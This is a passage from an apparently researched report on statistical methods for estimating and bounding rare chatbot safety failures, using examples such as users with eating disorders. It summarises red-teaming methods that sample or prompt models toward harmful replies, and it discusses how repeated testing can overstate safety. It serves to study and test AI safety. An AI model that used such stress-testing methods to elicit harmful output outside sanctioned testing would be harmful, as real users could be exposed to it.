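| Yang and colleagues | Replies to a fixed prompt | A chosen token anywhere in the reply | Over 800 times for the rarest events |
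| Liu and colleagues | Replies to a fixed prompt | Toxic stories and harmful answers | About 2 times on one prompt |

These savings can't be used to rank the methods. Plain sampling needs more samples as events get rarer, so a method tested on rarer events has more to save. In the one direct comparison on harmful requests, Liu and colleagues gave each method 1,024 samples. Across three categories of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, their method's estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method. But they ran each test only five times, and the more accurate method was their own.

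A precise estimate for one prompt may not hold when another user asks the same thing in different words. Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated failure rate rose from 0.02% to 45% with the most harmful rewrite. Using the worst of 25 rewrites exaggerates the typical difference, but they found shifts of several orders of magnitude for many requests. They also used their estimates to predict the worst result among many new queries. They say that modeling the ordinary prompts users send would be valuable future work.

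### Extending the method to whole conversations

Angell and colleagues also propose a formula for conversations, which they have not tested. Let *u_t* be the user's message at turn *t* and *y_t* the reply. The opening message comes from data on real prompts, and a simulated user writes the later ones. An unsafe version of the chatbot writes the replies, and the weight of a conversation with *n* turns is

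w = ∏ p(y_t | u_1, y_1, …, u_t) / q(y_t | u_1, y_1, …, u_t), for t = 1 to n.

The average of *w* times the failure indicator estimates the failure rate. The weight needs no ratio for the user's messages, because the same simulated user would answer the original chatbot. If the tester also made dangerous user behaviour more common, each user message would need its own ratio.

Multiplying ratios over many turns makes the weights very uneven. Suppose each ratio is 0.5 half the time and 1.5 the other half. After 10 turns, the effective sample size is about 11% of the number of conversations drawn, and after 20 turns it is about 1%. It would be far smaller for a history covering months of sessions, unless the proposal changed only a few important replies.

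Weighted ensemble sampling might suit conversations better, because it doesn't require the ratio p/q. A tester could run many simulated conversations, pause after each session, and copy those that are becoming dangerous. Liu and colleagues tested only single replies, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on whole conversations.

The result is a failure rate for simulated users, which may differ from the rate for real users. For example, if a crisis develops in five steps and real users are twice as likely as simulated ones to continue at each step, the full sequence occurs 32 times as often in reality as in the simulation.

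### Why the frequency of a history is only a guess

A language model generates text by calculating a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply gives the exact probability of the whole reply, so anyone with access to these probabilities can calculate the ratio p/q for replies. Outside testers of commercial chatbots often don't have this access.

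No similar calculation exists for people. A language model can assign a probability to a user's message, but that probability reflects its training text, not the share of users who would write the message. Counting histories in logs doesn't work either, because most possible histories will never appear there.

Testers therefore have to sort histories into broad groups and estimate how common each group is. This reduces the unknown distribution to a few numbers, but the histories within each group must also be realistic. If the tester's dangerous histories are more severe than real ones, the 5% failure rate will be too high even if the 0.1% share is right.

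Weighting histories doesn't require access to the chatbot's internals, so an outside tester with good estimates of how often those histories occur in real use could apply the method to any commercial product.

### Usage logs, surveys and assumed ranges

Developers can estimate the frequencies from usage logs. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 accounts and find 10 dangerous histories. The estimated share is 0.1%, with a relative standard error of about 32%. Combining this with the 20% error from the chatbot tests gives a total error of √(0.20² + 0.32²), or about 38%. The reviewers would have to read about 25,000 accounts to bring the error in the share alone down to 20%.

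An automated detector is cheaper, but its errors carry over to the estimated failure rate. If false alarms more than double the measured share of dangerous histories, as in the earlier example of psychosis and mania, they also more than double that estimate.

A safer use of a detector is to choose which logged histories to replay. The developer knows exactly what share of histories the detector flags, so the weights are correct even if many flags are wrong. Suppose the detector flags 90% of dangerous histories and 1% of the others. Only about 8% of flagged histories are dangerous, so the tester must replay about 6,000 flagged histories to measure their failure rate with a 20% error. The tester must also sample unflagged histories, because a tenth of the failures come from dangerous histories that the detector missed. A small sample of unflagged histories will usually show no failures, leaving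 the estimate about 10% too low.

Outside testers can use surveys instead, but they usually have to combine several. Suppose 2% of users have an eating disorder, 10% of those ask the chatbot about weight, and half of that group have told it about the disorder. Multiplying these figures gives 0.1% of users. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true share could be anywhere from 0.0125% to 0.8%. A survey that asked the same people all three questions would avoid multiplying separate estimates, although some people would not want to answer.

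When the evidence is this weak, testers can report results for a range of assumed frequencies. This requires no new tests, because they can reuse the same replies with different weights. If the chatbot fails on 5% of dangerous histories, the results are:

| Assumed share of dangerous histories | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 in 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 2,000 |

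A developer can also start from an acceptable failure rate and calculate how common dangerous histories can be before the chatbot exceeds it. If the limit is one failure in 10,000, dangerous histories must make up less than 0.2% of the population. Checking whether the share is below 0.2% may take much less data than measuring it precisely. For instance, if the reviewers had found 60 dangerous histories in their sample of 10,000 accounts instead of 10, the developer would already know that the chatbot was over the limit.

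## Confidence bounds from a finite set of test users

When a test produces no failures, a claim that failures are rare has to be based on an *upper confidence bound*. This is roughly the highest failure rate that the result doesn't rule out.

Suppose a tester draws *n* users independently from the reference population and gives each of them one conversation. If a share *p* of such conversations fail, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

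(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Three hundred users without a failure give a bound of 0.99%, which supports the claim "below 1%". Claiming "below 1 in 10,000" requires about 30,000 users without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact minimums as 299 users for 1%, 2,995 for 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

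The 95% means that if many testers used this method, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above the true rate. It doesn't mean that this particular chatbot's true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that probability also depends on how safe the chatbot seemed before the test.

Existing tests are too small to support claims about rare failures. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score gives an upper bound of 0.14% on the failure rate.

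### When a few users fail

If *k* users fail, the bound is the value of *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, for i = 0 to k.

Statisticians call this the exact or Clopper-Pearson bound. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) writes it as a percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which most statistics software can calculate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) gives a short proof that the bound works. The bound falls below the true failure rate only when the test finds so few failures that, at the true rate, the chance of finding that few or fewer was less than 5%.

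| Users who fail | Bound with 300 users | Users needed to claim "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 2.56% | 773 |

The tester has to choose the number of users before the test. Someone who plans for 300, sees one failure and continues to 473 gives the chatbot a second chance to pass. If the true failure rate is 1%, this raises the chance of wrongly claiming that it is below 1% from about 5% to 7.5%.

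Researchers often report a 95% interval with a lower limit as well as an upper one, leaving 2.5% at each end. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found safety failures in 13 of 360 cases, or 3.6%, with an exact interval of 1.9% to 6.1%. Claude alone had 3 failures in 90 cases, with an interval of 0.7% to 9.4%, so its true rate could be anywhere from about one in 145 to one in 11.

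### Many conversations with few users

Building a test user with a long history takes a lot of work, so a tester might create only 200 and run 50 conversations with each. If none of the 10,000 conversations fails, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. This bound is too low because the formula assumes the conversations are independent. A chatbot that handles one user's anorexia well on Monday will probably handle it well on Tuesday too, so the second conversation adds less information than a conversation with someone new.

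Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here *m* is the number of conversations per user, and ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between users. ρ is 0 if a user's conversations are no more alike than conversations from different users, and 1 if each user's conversations all have the same outcome. The effective sample size is the total number of conversations divided by the design effect.

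With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 10,000 conversations count as about 926, and the bound rises to 0.32%. If each user's conversations are fully alike, they count as 200 and the bound is 1.5%. Spreading the same 10,000 conversations over more users helps a lot:

| Users | Conversations each | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.2) | Bound (ρ = 0.2) | Bound if fully alike |
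|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 926 | 0.32% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3,571 | 0.084% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% |

Adding conversations with the same users barely increases the effective sample size, which can never exceed the number of users divided by ρ. For 200 users, that limit is 1,000, and having 500 conversations with each user would raise the effective sample size only from 926 to 992.

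The correlation of 0.2 is invented, but tests of language models have found similar and much higher values. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), models answered 120 prompts 20 times each. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent answers. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, found a correlation of about 0.9 between questions based on the same rule. Neither measured correlation between conversations with the same user.

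A test without failures can't measure the correlation either. All the outcomes are the same, so there is no variation to divide into differences between and within users. The tester has to assume a value or use one from an earlier test that produced failures.

Even when the correlation is known, the bound depends on how failure rates are distributed across users. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the exact formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends modelling the clustering directly. The beta-binomial, one such model, assumes that users' failure rates vary smoothly around the average. With a correlation of 0.2, it gives a bound of about 0.14% for the 200 users. But the same correlation can also arise when a few users fail in one conversation out of five and everyone else never fails. Fifty conversations would almost certainly expose such a user, so at most about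 1.5% of users can fail this way, and the bound on the rate per conversation is a fifth of that, or 0.30%.

The 1.5% bound holds whatever the correlation is, because the tester treats each user as one trial, which fails if any of the 50 conversations fails. With no failures among 200 users, fewer than 1.5% of users would encounter a failure in 50 conversations, and the failure rate per conversation can't be higher than 1.5% either. If 50 conversations represent a year's use, 1.5% is also a bound on the average per-user risk for the year. A tester with no good evidence about the correlation should report this figure.

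Readers can't always make this correction from published results. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. The exact interval for the share of prompts with a bad response is 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 were bad, so readers can't calculate the share of bad responses.

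### Clustered standard errors and small samples

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argues that developers should correct for clustering whenever test questions come in related groups. He treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger set, and measures the clustering from the scores. If *sᵢ* is the score on question *i* and s̄ is the average of all *n* scores, the corrected standard error is

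SE_clustered = √(SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)),

where SE is the usual standard error and the sum covers every pair of different questions in the same group, counted in both orders. If questions in a group tend to go wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error rises. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was 3.05 times the usual one. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large.

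Suppose a test has 200 users with 50 conversations each, and one user encounters ten failures while the others encounter none. The failure rate is 0.1%. The usual standard error is 0.03 percentage points, and the clustered standard error is about three times as large, at 0.10 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 clustered standard errors on each side, from −0.1% to 0.3%, but a failure rate can't be negative.

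In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept intervals like Miller's for tests with thousands of questions, but not for small ones. These intervals rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions and a known true score, then checked how often each type of interval contained that score. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the theorem contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

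The simulated models' true scores were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the problem is much worse for a chatbot that rarely fails. If the true failure rate is 1% and the tester has 100 users, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures. The standard error is then zero, clustered or not, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, so a supposed 95% interval would contain the true rate only about 63% of the time. More data doesn't solve this if failures are rarer still, because ten thousand conversations without a failure also give a standard error of zero.

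Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian alternative that starts by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. After *k* failures in *n* tests, the rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + n − k. For 300 users without a failure, the 95% limit is 0.99%, the same as the exact bound to two decimal places. A tester who accepts the starting assumption can say that the rate has a 95% chance of being below that limit.

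For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues let each group have its own score and treat the strength of the clustering as unknown. In their simulations, this was the only method whose intervals were reliable at every sample size. However, the intervals depend on a prior assumption about the correlation within groups, which they set as equally likely to be above or below 0.59. The assumption matters less when the data contain enough failures to correct it, but a test without failures can't correct it.

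They also prefer the approximate Wilson interval to the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary. This is reasonable for comparing two models' scores. For a safety claim, the extra width seems worth accepting because the exact bound keeps its 95% guarantee at every failure rate and sample size. That guarantee still requires independent trials, as Chandrahas (2026) points out in *evalci*, a software library for such calculations. The library's method for clustered data resamples whole groups, but if no user failed, every resample also has no failures.

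### What the bound leaves out

These methods measure only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of users. By default, a confidence bound leaves out several other errors, which can be larger.

The test users may not represent real ones. Kaur points out that a test with no failures in one population sets no limit on the failure rate in another unless something links the two. Suppose 300 test users represent 95% of real users well, and the other 5% behave in ways the test doesn't cover. The bound for the whole population is then 0.95 × 0.99% + 5%, or about 6%, because the chatbot might fail with every user in that 5%. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), a confidence threshold meant to keep a model's error rate below 20% allowed error rates of up to 50.6% on a different set of questions.

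The same calculation applies to simulated users who behave unlike real people. If they always say clearly that they have anorexia, the bound doesn't cover people who only hint at it, however many users the tester simulates.

A judge that misses failures makes the bound too low. Suppose the judge catches 80% of failures and flags none of the 300 conversations. The rate of flagged failures is below 0.99%, so the rate of actual failures is below 0.99% / 0.8, or 1.24%. But the 80% is an estimate. If it comes from the judge catching 40 of 50 known failures, the true share could be as low as 66%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the tester can allow a 2.5% chance of error in each of the two steps. The bound on flagged failures is then 1.22%, and dividing by 0.66 gives a bound of about 1.8%, almost twice the original 0.99%.

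This assumes that the 50 known failures are as easy to spot as the ones in the test. Subtle failures are probably harder to spot, and a tester collecting known failures will tend to find the obvious ones. Asking the same judge to rate an item again doesn't help much. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item by a model were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

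Developers can also repeat a test until they pass. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a chatbot's instructions, all with a true failure rate of 1%, and tests each on 300 new users. Each version has a 4.9% chance of passing without a failure, so the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The developer could then publish "below 1%" for a version that passed, even though it is no safer than the others. Reusing the same 300 users is worse, because the developer can fix the replies to those users without making the chatbot safer for anyone else.

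Testers can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 attempts, which raises the bound for a clean result to 2.0%. They can also keep separate data for the final claim. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* uses one set of examples to write candidate prompts, a second to choose and certify one, and a third for the final evaluation. Kaur also recommends that testers publish their plans in advance and that independent bodies keep some test material secret.

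The bound applies only to the version tested. A newer model can do worse, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's simulated conversations about self-harm. The same model can also do worse if its memory system changes.

### Certified risk over a stated set of prompts

Some researchers calculate the probability of unsafe replies instead of counting them, which allows stronger claims. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) does this for models whose next-token probabilities are available. It builds a tree of possible replies to a given prompt. At each step it extends the most likely unfinished reply or checks a finished one against a fixed rule. The total probability of the replies confirmed as safe is a lower limit on the chance of a safe reply. Adding the probability of everything still unchecked gives an upper limit.

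For example, if the program has confirmed safe replies with a total probability of 60% and unsafe replies with a total probability of 25%, the chance of a safe reply is between 60% and 75%. These limits are certain for that prompt because they don't depend on random sampling. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the chance of a safe reply is below 90%.

To cover more than one prompt, the evaluation uses a distribution that combines a fixed list of requests with system messages designed to make the model misbehave. It draws 300 prompts at random for each of three tasks, counts how many are certified as risky, and calculates an exact confidence interval for the share of risky prompts. With 95% confidence, each of five models was risky on at least 42% of the prompts in a task about leaking private email addresses. On toxic text, the lower bound ranged from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for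 the worst model.

These figures are minimums, so they can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. To claim that a model is safe, an evaluator would have to count every unresolved prompt as possibly risky. For Qwen3-4B on toxic text, the program certified 54 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, leaving 104 unresolved. The share of risky prompts could therefore be anywhere from 14% to about 58%. Even a prompt certified as safe may produce an unsafe reply up to 10% of the time.

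The certificate assumes that the deployed model has the same weights and sampling settings as the one tested, and that the rule for judging replies is right. It covers only the stated distribution, which doesn't represent real use. Replies were limited to 16 or 32 tokens because the number of possible replies grows quickly with length, but advice about losing weight usually takes hundreds of tokens. The rule depends only on the reply, so a tester would need a separate rule for each kind of user to detect advice that is dangerous only for someone with anorexia.

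### Certificates for whole conversations

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to guarantee a minimum chance that a model stays safe throughout a conversation, even when an attacker adapts each message to the last reply. The simplest guarantee multiplies together the worst-case chances of staying safe on each turn. If each is 95%, the guaranteed chance is about 60% after ten turns (0.95¹⁰) and 36% after 20.

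Two changes improve on simple multiplication. The first is to sort conversations into clusters and calculate separate limits for staying within a cluster and for moving between clusters, since most turns stay in the same one. The second is to assume that a conversation far from becoming unsafe usually remains fairly far from it after one more turn. With both changes, GPT-4o's certified chance of staying safe over five turns rose from 44% to 55%. Over ten turns it was 32%. In actual attacks that escalated gradually, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn conversations and 62% of ten-turn ones.

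A guarantee of 55% is too weak to support a safety claim, and it holds only under narrow conditions. The attacker may change only about five characters of a given message. Mentioning an eating disorder changes far more, so the certificate doesn't cover differences between users. The clusters come from 500 safe conversations and may not include the situations an attacker creates. The default test for safety also relies on a refusal detector and a list of unsafe words, which would probably miss harmful advice in friendly language.

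The theory also requires the second assumption to hold in every safe situation and against every permitted attacker, but Liu, Chong and colleagues estimated it from 100 samples per cluster. Even if all 100 are safe, the exact bound allows a failure rate of 3% per turn. At that rate, the chance of 20 safe turns in a row is only about 54% (0.97²⁰). The observed results were all better than the certified limits, but a stronger attack might produce worse ones.

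For most chatbots, it is simpler to run whole conversations with independently drawn test users and count each user as one trial. This method doesn't guarantee safety against every possible attacker, but it needs no assumptions about how risk carries over from one turn to the next.

### Wording an accurate claim

An accurate claim states who the test users were, what counted as a failure and which version the developer tested. It also has to make clear that the bound is an average over users, since some groups may face a much higher risk. For the example with 300 users and an imperfect judge, a developer could write:

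> "Version 4.2, with memory switched on, had one conversation with each of 300 simulated adults. We drew their profiles and histories at random from our published model of adult users in March 2026. The judge found no failures under the rule we published before the test. In a separate check, it caught 40 of 50 known failures. Allowing for failures it may have missed, we are 95% confident that fewer than 1.8% of such conversations fail. We ran this test once. The result does not cover children, repeated use, later versions, or real users who behave differently from the simulated ones. The rate may be higher for some groups."

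## Average, tail and worst-case safety claims

The claim that fewer than 1.8% of conversations fail puts an upper bound on the average failure rate, so it can be true whether the risk is spread evenly across users or concentrated in a few. To distinguish these cases, a developer has to make a claim about how risk varies between users.

An average claim puts an upper limit on the *mean* risk per user across the whole population. A tail claim concerns the users at highest risk and can use either of two measures. The 99% *quantile* is the smallest value *x* for which at least 99% of users have a risk of *x* or less. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the mean risk among a set share of the users at highest risk, such as the top 1%. A worst-case claim puts an upper limit on the *maximum* risk of any user.

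These can be very different for the same chatbot. Here is an invented population of 10,000 users:

| Group | Users | Each user's yearly risk | Users expected to meet a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults without an eating disorder | 7,910 | 0.1% | 7.9 |
| Teenagers without an eating disorder | 1,990 | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| Adults with an eating disorder | 90 | 10% | 9.0 |
| Teenagers with an eating disorder | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |

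The mean is 24.9 / 10,000, or about 0.25%. The 99% quantile is only 0.1%, because the 100 users with an eating disorder are exactly the 1% above it. One more such user would raise it to 10%. The CVaR of the riskiest 1% is (9 + 6) / 100, or 15%, and the maximum is 60%.

### When each claim is useful

The average failure rate reflects total harm. Multiplying it by the number of users gives the number of people who will probably encounter a failure, which is about 25 here. If failures are equally severe, the chatbot version with the lower average hurts fewer people.

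But the average can improve while the people most at risk do worse. Suppose an update halves the risk for users without an eating disorder and raises it from 60% to 100% for the ten teenagers with one. The expected number of users who meet a failure drops from 24.9 to about 24, even though all ten teenagers now meet one. An average can account for severity by weighting failures. If a failure counts ten times as much for these teenagers, the update raises the weighted total from about 79 to 114. Someone who thinks it is unfair to concentrate risk on a few people, however severe the harm, would still object to relying on an average.

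CVaR protects minorities that the average hides, without anyone having to name them. In the example, no group that makes up at least 1% of users can have a mean risk above 15%. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier proposal to use CVaR as a measure of fairness between groups.

Tail claims depend on an arbitrary cut-off. The mean risk is 60% for the riskiest 0.1% of users, 15% for the riskiest 1% and 3.1% for the riskiest 5%, so a developer could publish whichever figure sounds best. Fixing the cut-off before the test or publishing results for many cut-offs prevents this.

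A worst-case claim suits irreversible harm, such as a death, because lower risks for other users don't compensate the person who dies. It also suits users whom the developer can't identify, such as a 15-year-old who passes as an adult, because the developer can't give them a safer version.

Among hundreds of millions of users, somebody almost certainly has a conversation history that makes the chatbot fail. The maximum failure rate across users may therefore be close to 100% for every chatbot, and a developer could lower it only by having the chatbot refuse nearly everything. A worst-case claim is more practical for a narrow failure that software can prevent for everyone. For example, a filter could block every reply that recommends eating fewer than 800 calories a day. The evidence for the claim would then come mainly from checking the filter.

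### What 299 users can show

If a tester draws 299 users at random and measures each one's yearly risk exactly, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 99% of all users have a risk no higher than the highest risk measured.

This can be wrong only if all 299 draws miss the riskiest 1% of users, which has a probability of 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The calculation is the same as for a test without failures, except that drawing a user from the riskiest 1% takes the place of observing a failure. The tester has to sample users rather than conversations, because sampling conversations would include too many heavy users.

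In the invented population, the largest of the 299 sampled risks would most likely be 10%. The resulting claim, that at least 99% of users have a risk of 10% or less, is true but very cautious, since the actual 99th percentile is 0.1%. The sample would include at least one of the ten teenagers with an eating disorder only about 26% of the time.

Measuring each user's yearly risk of a failure takes more simulation than estimating the average across users. One simulated year per user is enough for the average, which is estimated by the share of those years with a failure. But a single year can't show whether a particular user's risk is 0.1% or 10%. Even 100 simulated years without a failure only show, with 95% confidence, that this user's risk is below 3%.

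The tester can use these upper bounds in place of exact risks. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that a randomly drawn user is among the riskiest 1% and has a valid bound is at least 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095. This raises the number of users needed from 299 to 314, because the chance that none of the 314 meets both conditions is at most 0.9905³¹⁴, just under 5%. Simulating 100 years for each user gives 31,400 simulated years, or 3.14 million conversations if each user has 100 a year.

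The reported bound may still be far above the true risk. If every user's true risk were 0.1%, about 31 of those years would contain a failure. At least one user would probably have two, which would give that user a bound of about 6%, and the tester would have to report 6% for the whole population.

### Why sampling can't bound the maximum

If one user in a million is certain to meet a failure, a random sample of 30,000 users has a 97% chance of including no such user. A larger sample could still miss even rarer users. Snell and colleagues' method therefore assumes that any risk above the largest observation could be as high as the maximum known in advance to be possible, which is 100% for a probability.

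The same problem affects CVaR, because part of the tail may lie above the largest observation. Suppose every sampled user has an exactly measured risk of 0.1%. Using only the largest observation, the tester gets these 95% bounds:

| Users sampled | Share of users who may have a higher risk | Bound on the mean risk of the riskiest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | about 100% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |
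| 29,956 | 0.01% | 1.1% |

In the first row, everyone in the riskiest 1% could still be certain to meet a failure. Yet data from the same 299 users support the claim that at least 99% of users have a risk of 0.1% or less. A quantile is much easier to bound than CVaR because it doesn't depend on how high the risk is beyond the cut-off.

### Quantile risk control and Prompt Risk Control

Snell and colleagues' *quantile risk control* uses the whole sample. The tester gives each case a *loss*, a number for how bad the outcome was, and sorts the losses. The method then calculates an upper limit on every quantile at once. From these limits it can bound any weighted average of quantiles,

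R = ∫ ψ(p) F⁻¹(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1,

where *F⁻¹(p)* is the loss at quantile *p* and *ψ(p)* is its weight. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight evenly on the top 1% gives the CVaR of the riskiest 1%.

All the limits hold at the same time with a chosen confidence, such as 95%, so a developer can report many cut-offs without weakening the guarantee. This helps with the objection that the cut-off is arbitrary. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the loss distribution, but it does assume the cases are independent draws from the population the system will face. The bounds can be loose. On an image-labelling task, the best guarantee for the CVaR was 0.419, while the actual value was 0.207.

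*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses such bounds to choose a chatbot's standing instructions. The method tests candidate instructions and keeps those whose bound is below a limit. All the instructions it keeps meet the limit, with the chosen level of confidence. The method also assumes that the test queries are independent draws from real use.

In one experiment, the researchers required at least 92.5% of replies to have a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. They tried 20 sets of instructions on 3,500 queries. The set with the highest helpfulness score failed this requirement on new queries, while the most helpful set that had passed an earlier check met it.

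This guarantee is about replies, so the 7.5% it leaves out could all go to the same 7.5% of users, or every user could get seven or eight of them in 100. To make a claim about users, a tester would have to use each person's measured risk as the loss, which takes the additional resources described above. Zollo and colleagues also warn that their guarantees don't cover each individual.

They offer a correction for tests whose queries differ from those in real use. It needs an unscored sample of real queries and assumes that the same query leads to the same distribution of losses in testing and in real use. When they moved from ordinary queries to deliberately harmful ones, the uncorrected upper limit on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly too low because the actual median was 0.00083. The corrected limit held, but at 0.01541 it was about 19 times the actual value. For a chatbot with memory,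 the assumption fails if "the same query" is defined without the user's history.

### Controlling the tail of human-rated harm

Both methods assume that the losses are measured correctly, though a machine often produces them. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) aim to limit the CVaR of harm as rated by people. The chatbot writes several candidate replies, and a program discards those with a machine score above a threshold. If no reply remains, the chatbot declines to answer. They use a sample of replies rated by people to find the highest threshold that keeps the estimated CVaR, plus a margin for error, within the limit.

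The guarantee holds even if the automated scorer often disagrees with people, though a poor scorer may make the chatbot decline more often. The guarantee would cover failures that depend on the user only if the raters saw each user's profile. The method assumes that the rated prompts are independent draws from the population of interest and that ratings have a fixed range. The paper's introduction describes the guarantee as holding for finite samples, but the main theorem applies only as the number of rated prompts grows without limit.

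Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, using samples of 200 cases. On three image or text tasks, Chen and colleagues' method kept the CVaR within the limit in only about 84% of runs, which Shi and colleagues count as a failure to provide the promised control.

Their own method sorts the *n* losses in the sample, which divides the range of possible losses into *n* + 1 intervals. If *m* new cases come from the same population, every arrangement of them among the intervals is equally likely. The method raises each new loss to the top of its interval and works out how large the tail risk could be across these arrangements. The resulting guarantee holds for finite samples but covers only the risk in a batch of *m* new cases. The method requires independent draws from one population and a loss that moves in only one direction as the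 threshold changes.

In the same experiments, this method kept the CVaR within the limit in 93% to 96% of runs. Quantile risk control did so in every run but was far more cautious. Its best version left an average gap of 0.32 to 0.34 between the actual CVaR and the limit, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for the new method. None of the three tasks involved a chatbot.

### Extrapolating to the riskiest of many queries

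A tester can try to forecast what lies beyond the largest observation instead of assuming the worst. This would be useful for failures too rare to appear in a test. But *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's forecasts from deployment-like conversations lose resolution when events are rare enough.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability *p* that a given query produces an unwanted reply. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with *p*. Their scaling assumption is that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share *S* that exceeds a score falls in a straight line:

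log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend it to rarer queries.

The same calculation could apply to users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one test user in 100 has a risk of at least 1.1% and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 6.6%. These risks have scores of −1.5 and −1.0, so the score rises by 0.5 each time users become ten times rarer. The forecast score for one user in 10,000 is −0.5, or a risk of 19%. For one user in a million, it is 0.5, or a risk of 55%.

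Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for dangerous information, using four Claude models. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The probabilities were mostly tiny, so the average error was less than two percentage points. In a second test, on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, the average error was five percentage points.

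In these tests, the small and large samples came from the same source. Similarly, Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 paraphrased requests into two parts. The paraphrases came from only 309 original requests, so nearly all of the originals would have had versions in both parts. Tests like these can't show what happens when a new kind of request appears.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found much less encouraging results on real prompts marked as toxic. Their forecasts of the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word were too low for all eleven models. Their analysis shows that this can happen when the small sample contains none of a rare, riskier kind of input, because the line used for the forecast then describes only the common inputs.

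Vulnerable users could make the forecast wrong in the same way. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a random sample of 1,000 users will include none of them about half the time. A line fitted to the other users may be useless for predicting this group's risk. Testing with invented users adds another problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that a very small overall difference between two populations can become arbitrarily large far out in the tail. The forecast also needs accurate risks for the ten riskiest users in the sample, and finding those ten takes many repeated tests.

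Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures follow the forecast line more closely. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. But the training set has to be large enough to include the rare inputs, so the method is little help with a kind of user nobody has thought of.

### The worst risk among named groups

A compromise between average and worst-case claims is to name groups in advance, measure the risk in each and make a claim about the group with the highest risk. Snell and colleagues did this with data on nursery school applications, bounding CVaR separately for families in two financial situations. A chatbot tester could do the same for groups such as teenagers and people with an eating disorder. This protects people in small groups better than an overall average does, and it doesn't require finding the single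 riskiest user.

The result depends heavily on how the tester draws the groups. For the invented population, the highest group mean is:

| How the tester divides users | Highest mean risk in any group |
|---|---|
| No division | 0.25% |
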